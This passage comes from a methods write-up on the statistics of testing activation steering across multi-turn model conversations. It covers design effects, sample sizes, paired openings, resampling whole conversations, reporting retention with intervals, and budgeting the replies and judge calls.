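design effect = 1 + (n − 1) × ρ

Here n is the number of replies per conversation and ρ is the correlation between replies in the same conversation. With 30 conversations of 20 replies and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5. The 600 replies therefore carry as much information as about 57 independent replies (600 / 10.5).

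If half of the replies pass, treating all 600 as independent gives a margin of error of 4 percentage points, but the correct margin is about 13. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found an error of similar size in a reading test with several questions per passage, where standard errors were about three times as large when they allowed for the grouping of questions by passage.

Longer conversations do little to help, as the next table shows for the same correlation:

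| Conversations | Turns each | Replies | Design effect | Equivalent independent replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 | 150 | 3 | 50 |
| 30 | 20 | 600 | 10.5 | 57 |
| 60 | 10 | 600 | 5.5 | 109 |
| 120 | 5 | 600 | 3 | 200 |

Lengthening the conversations, even without limit, would raise the 30 in the first row only to 60. Long conversations are needed to see what happens at turn 20, but greater precision requires more conversations.

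The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption that researchers should replace with an estimate from the tuning conversations. Even a low correlation can matter if the groups are large. In Temkit's data the correlation within each test item was 0.066, but with about 133 results per item, 8,387 results gave about as much information as 870 independent results. The formula also assumes that turns 1 and 2 are as strongly correlated as turns 1 and 20, so it is better for planning a test than for analysing one.

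Conversations can themselves be grouped, for example by the five concepts that Xenos and colleagues used. The conversation is the right unit of analysis for a claim about those five concepts. A claim about steering in general has to treat each concept as one unit, which leaves a very small sample of five.

### How many conversations to run

Both versions of the model should start from the same openings, so that researchers can subtract one version's score from the other's within each pair. Some openings invite cheerfulness from either version, and subtraction removes that variation. If the two versions' scores are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. (Miller also recommends pairing, but gives the reduction in this case as a third, which doesn't follow from the variance formula.) The benefit probably shrinks in later turns, as the paired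 conversations diverge.

For the main comparison, each opening gives one number: the effect at turn 1 minus the average effect over ten turns. If s is the standard deviation of these numbers and d is the smallest overstatement worth detecting, the number of openings needed is

n = 7.84 × s² / d²

The constant 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If s is 2.5 points on a 10-point trait scale, detecting an overstatement of 1 point takes 7.84 × 6.25 = 49 openings, and detecting half a point takes 196. With 100 openings, the protocol could detect a difference of about 0.7 points. With 30, it could detect only about 1.3 points, so a non-significant result would not rule out a decline.

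Adding new openings improves precision more than running each opening twice. A second run reduces the variance from the model's sampling but not the variance from differences between openings. If each source accounts for half of the variance, a second run cuts the total by a quarter, while doubling the number of openings halves it for the same number of replies. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce this sampling variance, because doing so changes the behaviour under test. In steering experiments, a lower temperature could also encourage repetitive loops.

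### Resampling whole conversations

A bootstrap gives an interval for almost any summary, including a ratio, by showing how much the result depends on which openings happened to be in the test:

1. Draw 100 openings at random from the 100 in the test, putting each one back before the next draw. Some will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each opening drawn, take all its turns in all conditions.
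3. Recalculate every result, such as the effect at each turn and retention.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the values for each result form its interval.

Step 2 is essential, because drawing single replies would treat them as independent again. An invented test with only four openings shows how the calculation works:

| Opening | Effect at turn 1 | Effect at turn 10 |
|---|---|---|
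| A | 4 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 1 |

The average effects are 4 and 2, so retention is 50%. If the first draw is B, B, C and D, the averages are 4.25 and 1.5, and retention is 35%. If the next is A, C, C and D, the averages are 3.5 and 2.5, and retention is 71%. With so few openings, the result depends heavily on which ones are included.

Resampling can't fully make up for a small test. *GYROval* cites advice that methods for grouped data need about 50 groups, and warns that with 11 to 20 groups a nominal 5% risk of a false alarm rises to 8% to 12%. That advice concerns standard errors calculated by formula, but a bootstrap of a few conversations is also likely to give intervals that are too narrow. For small grouped tests, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) favours a Bayesian model in which each group has its own success rate, which varies around an overall rate.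 For ordinary averages and differences, the Python library *evalci* (2026) calculates grouped standard errors and sample sizes.

Retention is calculated by dividing by the turn-1 effect, so it is unreliable when that effect could be close to zero. If the turn-1 effect is 4, with an interval from 3 to 5, and the later effect is 2, retention is roughly 40% to 67%. If the turn-1 effect is 0.5, with an interval from −0.5 to 1.5, the divisor could be small and either positive or negative. A later effect of 0.25 would then give a retention of 250% with a divisor of 0.1 and −250% with a divisor of −0.1.

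Yang and colleagues calculate their ratio only when the original gain is at least 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 2. This fixed minimum is useful, but it doesn't account for uncertainty. A stricter rule would require the lower end of the interval for the turn-1 effect to exceed the minimum. Researchers can safely report the difference between the early and late effects in every case.

### Reporting the results

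The main table should give the effect at every turn, with its interval. An invented extract for 100 openings might look like this:

| | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered | 7.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Unsteered | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Steering effect | 4.0 (3.5 to 4.5) | 3.1 (2.6 to 3.6) | 2.4 (1.9 to 2.9) |
| Retention | 100% | 78% (66% to 89%) | 60% (49% to 71%) |

Fluency, relevance, repetition and the joint score need the same treatment.

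The worst turn is the one with the smallest steering effect. Reporting it can reveal a dip that an average would hide, but the lowest of ten noisy estimates tends to be too low. If the true effect were the same at every turn, and each estimate had an independent error of 0.5 points, the lowest estimate would be about 0.8 points below the true effect on average. To avoid this bias, researchers can use half of the openings to identify the worst turn and the other half to estimate the effect at that turn.

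The share of conversations with at least one failed reply is often more useful to a service than the share of replies that fail, but it is very sensitive to false alarms. A judge that wrongly fails 5% of good replies would find at least one failure in about 40% of perfect ten-turn conversations (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Running the same fluency, relevance and repetition checks on the unsteered model gives a sense of how many failures to expect without steering, and a person should read a sample of the flagged conversations.

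### What the protocol costs

| Part of the test | Replies |
|---|---|
| Tuning: five strengths, no steering, and three wordings for each prompting condition, on 30 openings | 3,600 |
| Five full conditions on 100 openings | 5,000 |
| Five turns after switching steering off, with two versions of the cache | 1,000 |
| Extra replies at turn 10 for the current-reply effect | 300 |
| Total | 9,900 |

At 300 tokens each, the replies total about 3 million tokens, a modest amount for a small model. A simulated user would also have to write about 8,500 messages. With three ratings per reply, the judge needs about 30,000 calls, so judging could easily cost more than generating the replies. These figures are for one vector. A study of ten vectors would need about ten times as many steered conversations, but it could use the same unsteered conversations for all of them.

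A smaller version can still answer the main question. It produces 900 replies from 50 openings, six turns and three conditions: unsteered, steered throughout and prompted every turn. Tuning on 15 further openings, with three steering strengths and no steering, adds 360 replies. The total is 1,260, about an eighth of the full protocol. A fixed list of follow-up questions replaces the simulated user, and people check 60 replies instead of 200.

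If the results vary between openings as much as in the earlier example, 50 openings are enough to detect an overstatement of about 1 point on a 10-point scale. The smaller version leaves out the random vector, the switched-off condition and the extra replies at the end, so it could show that the first reply overstates the effect, but not whether the vector, the cache or the earlier text is responsible.
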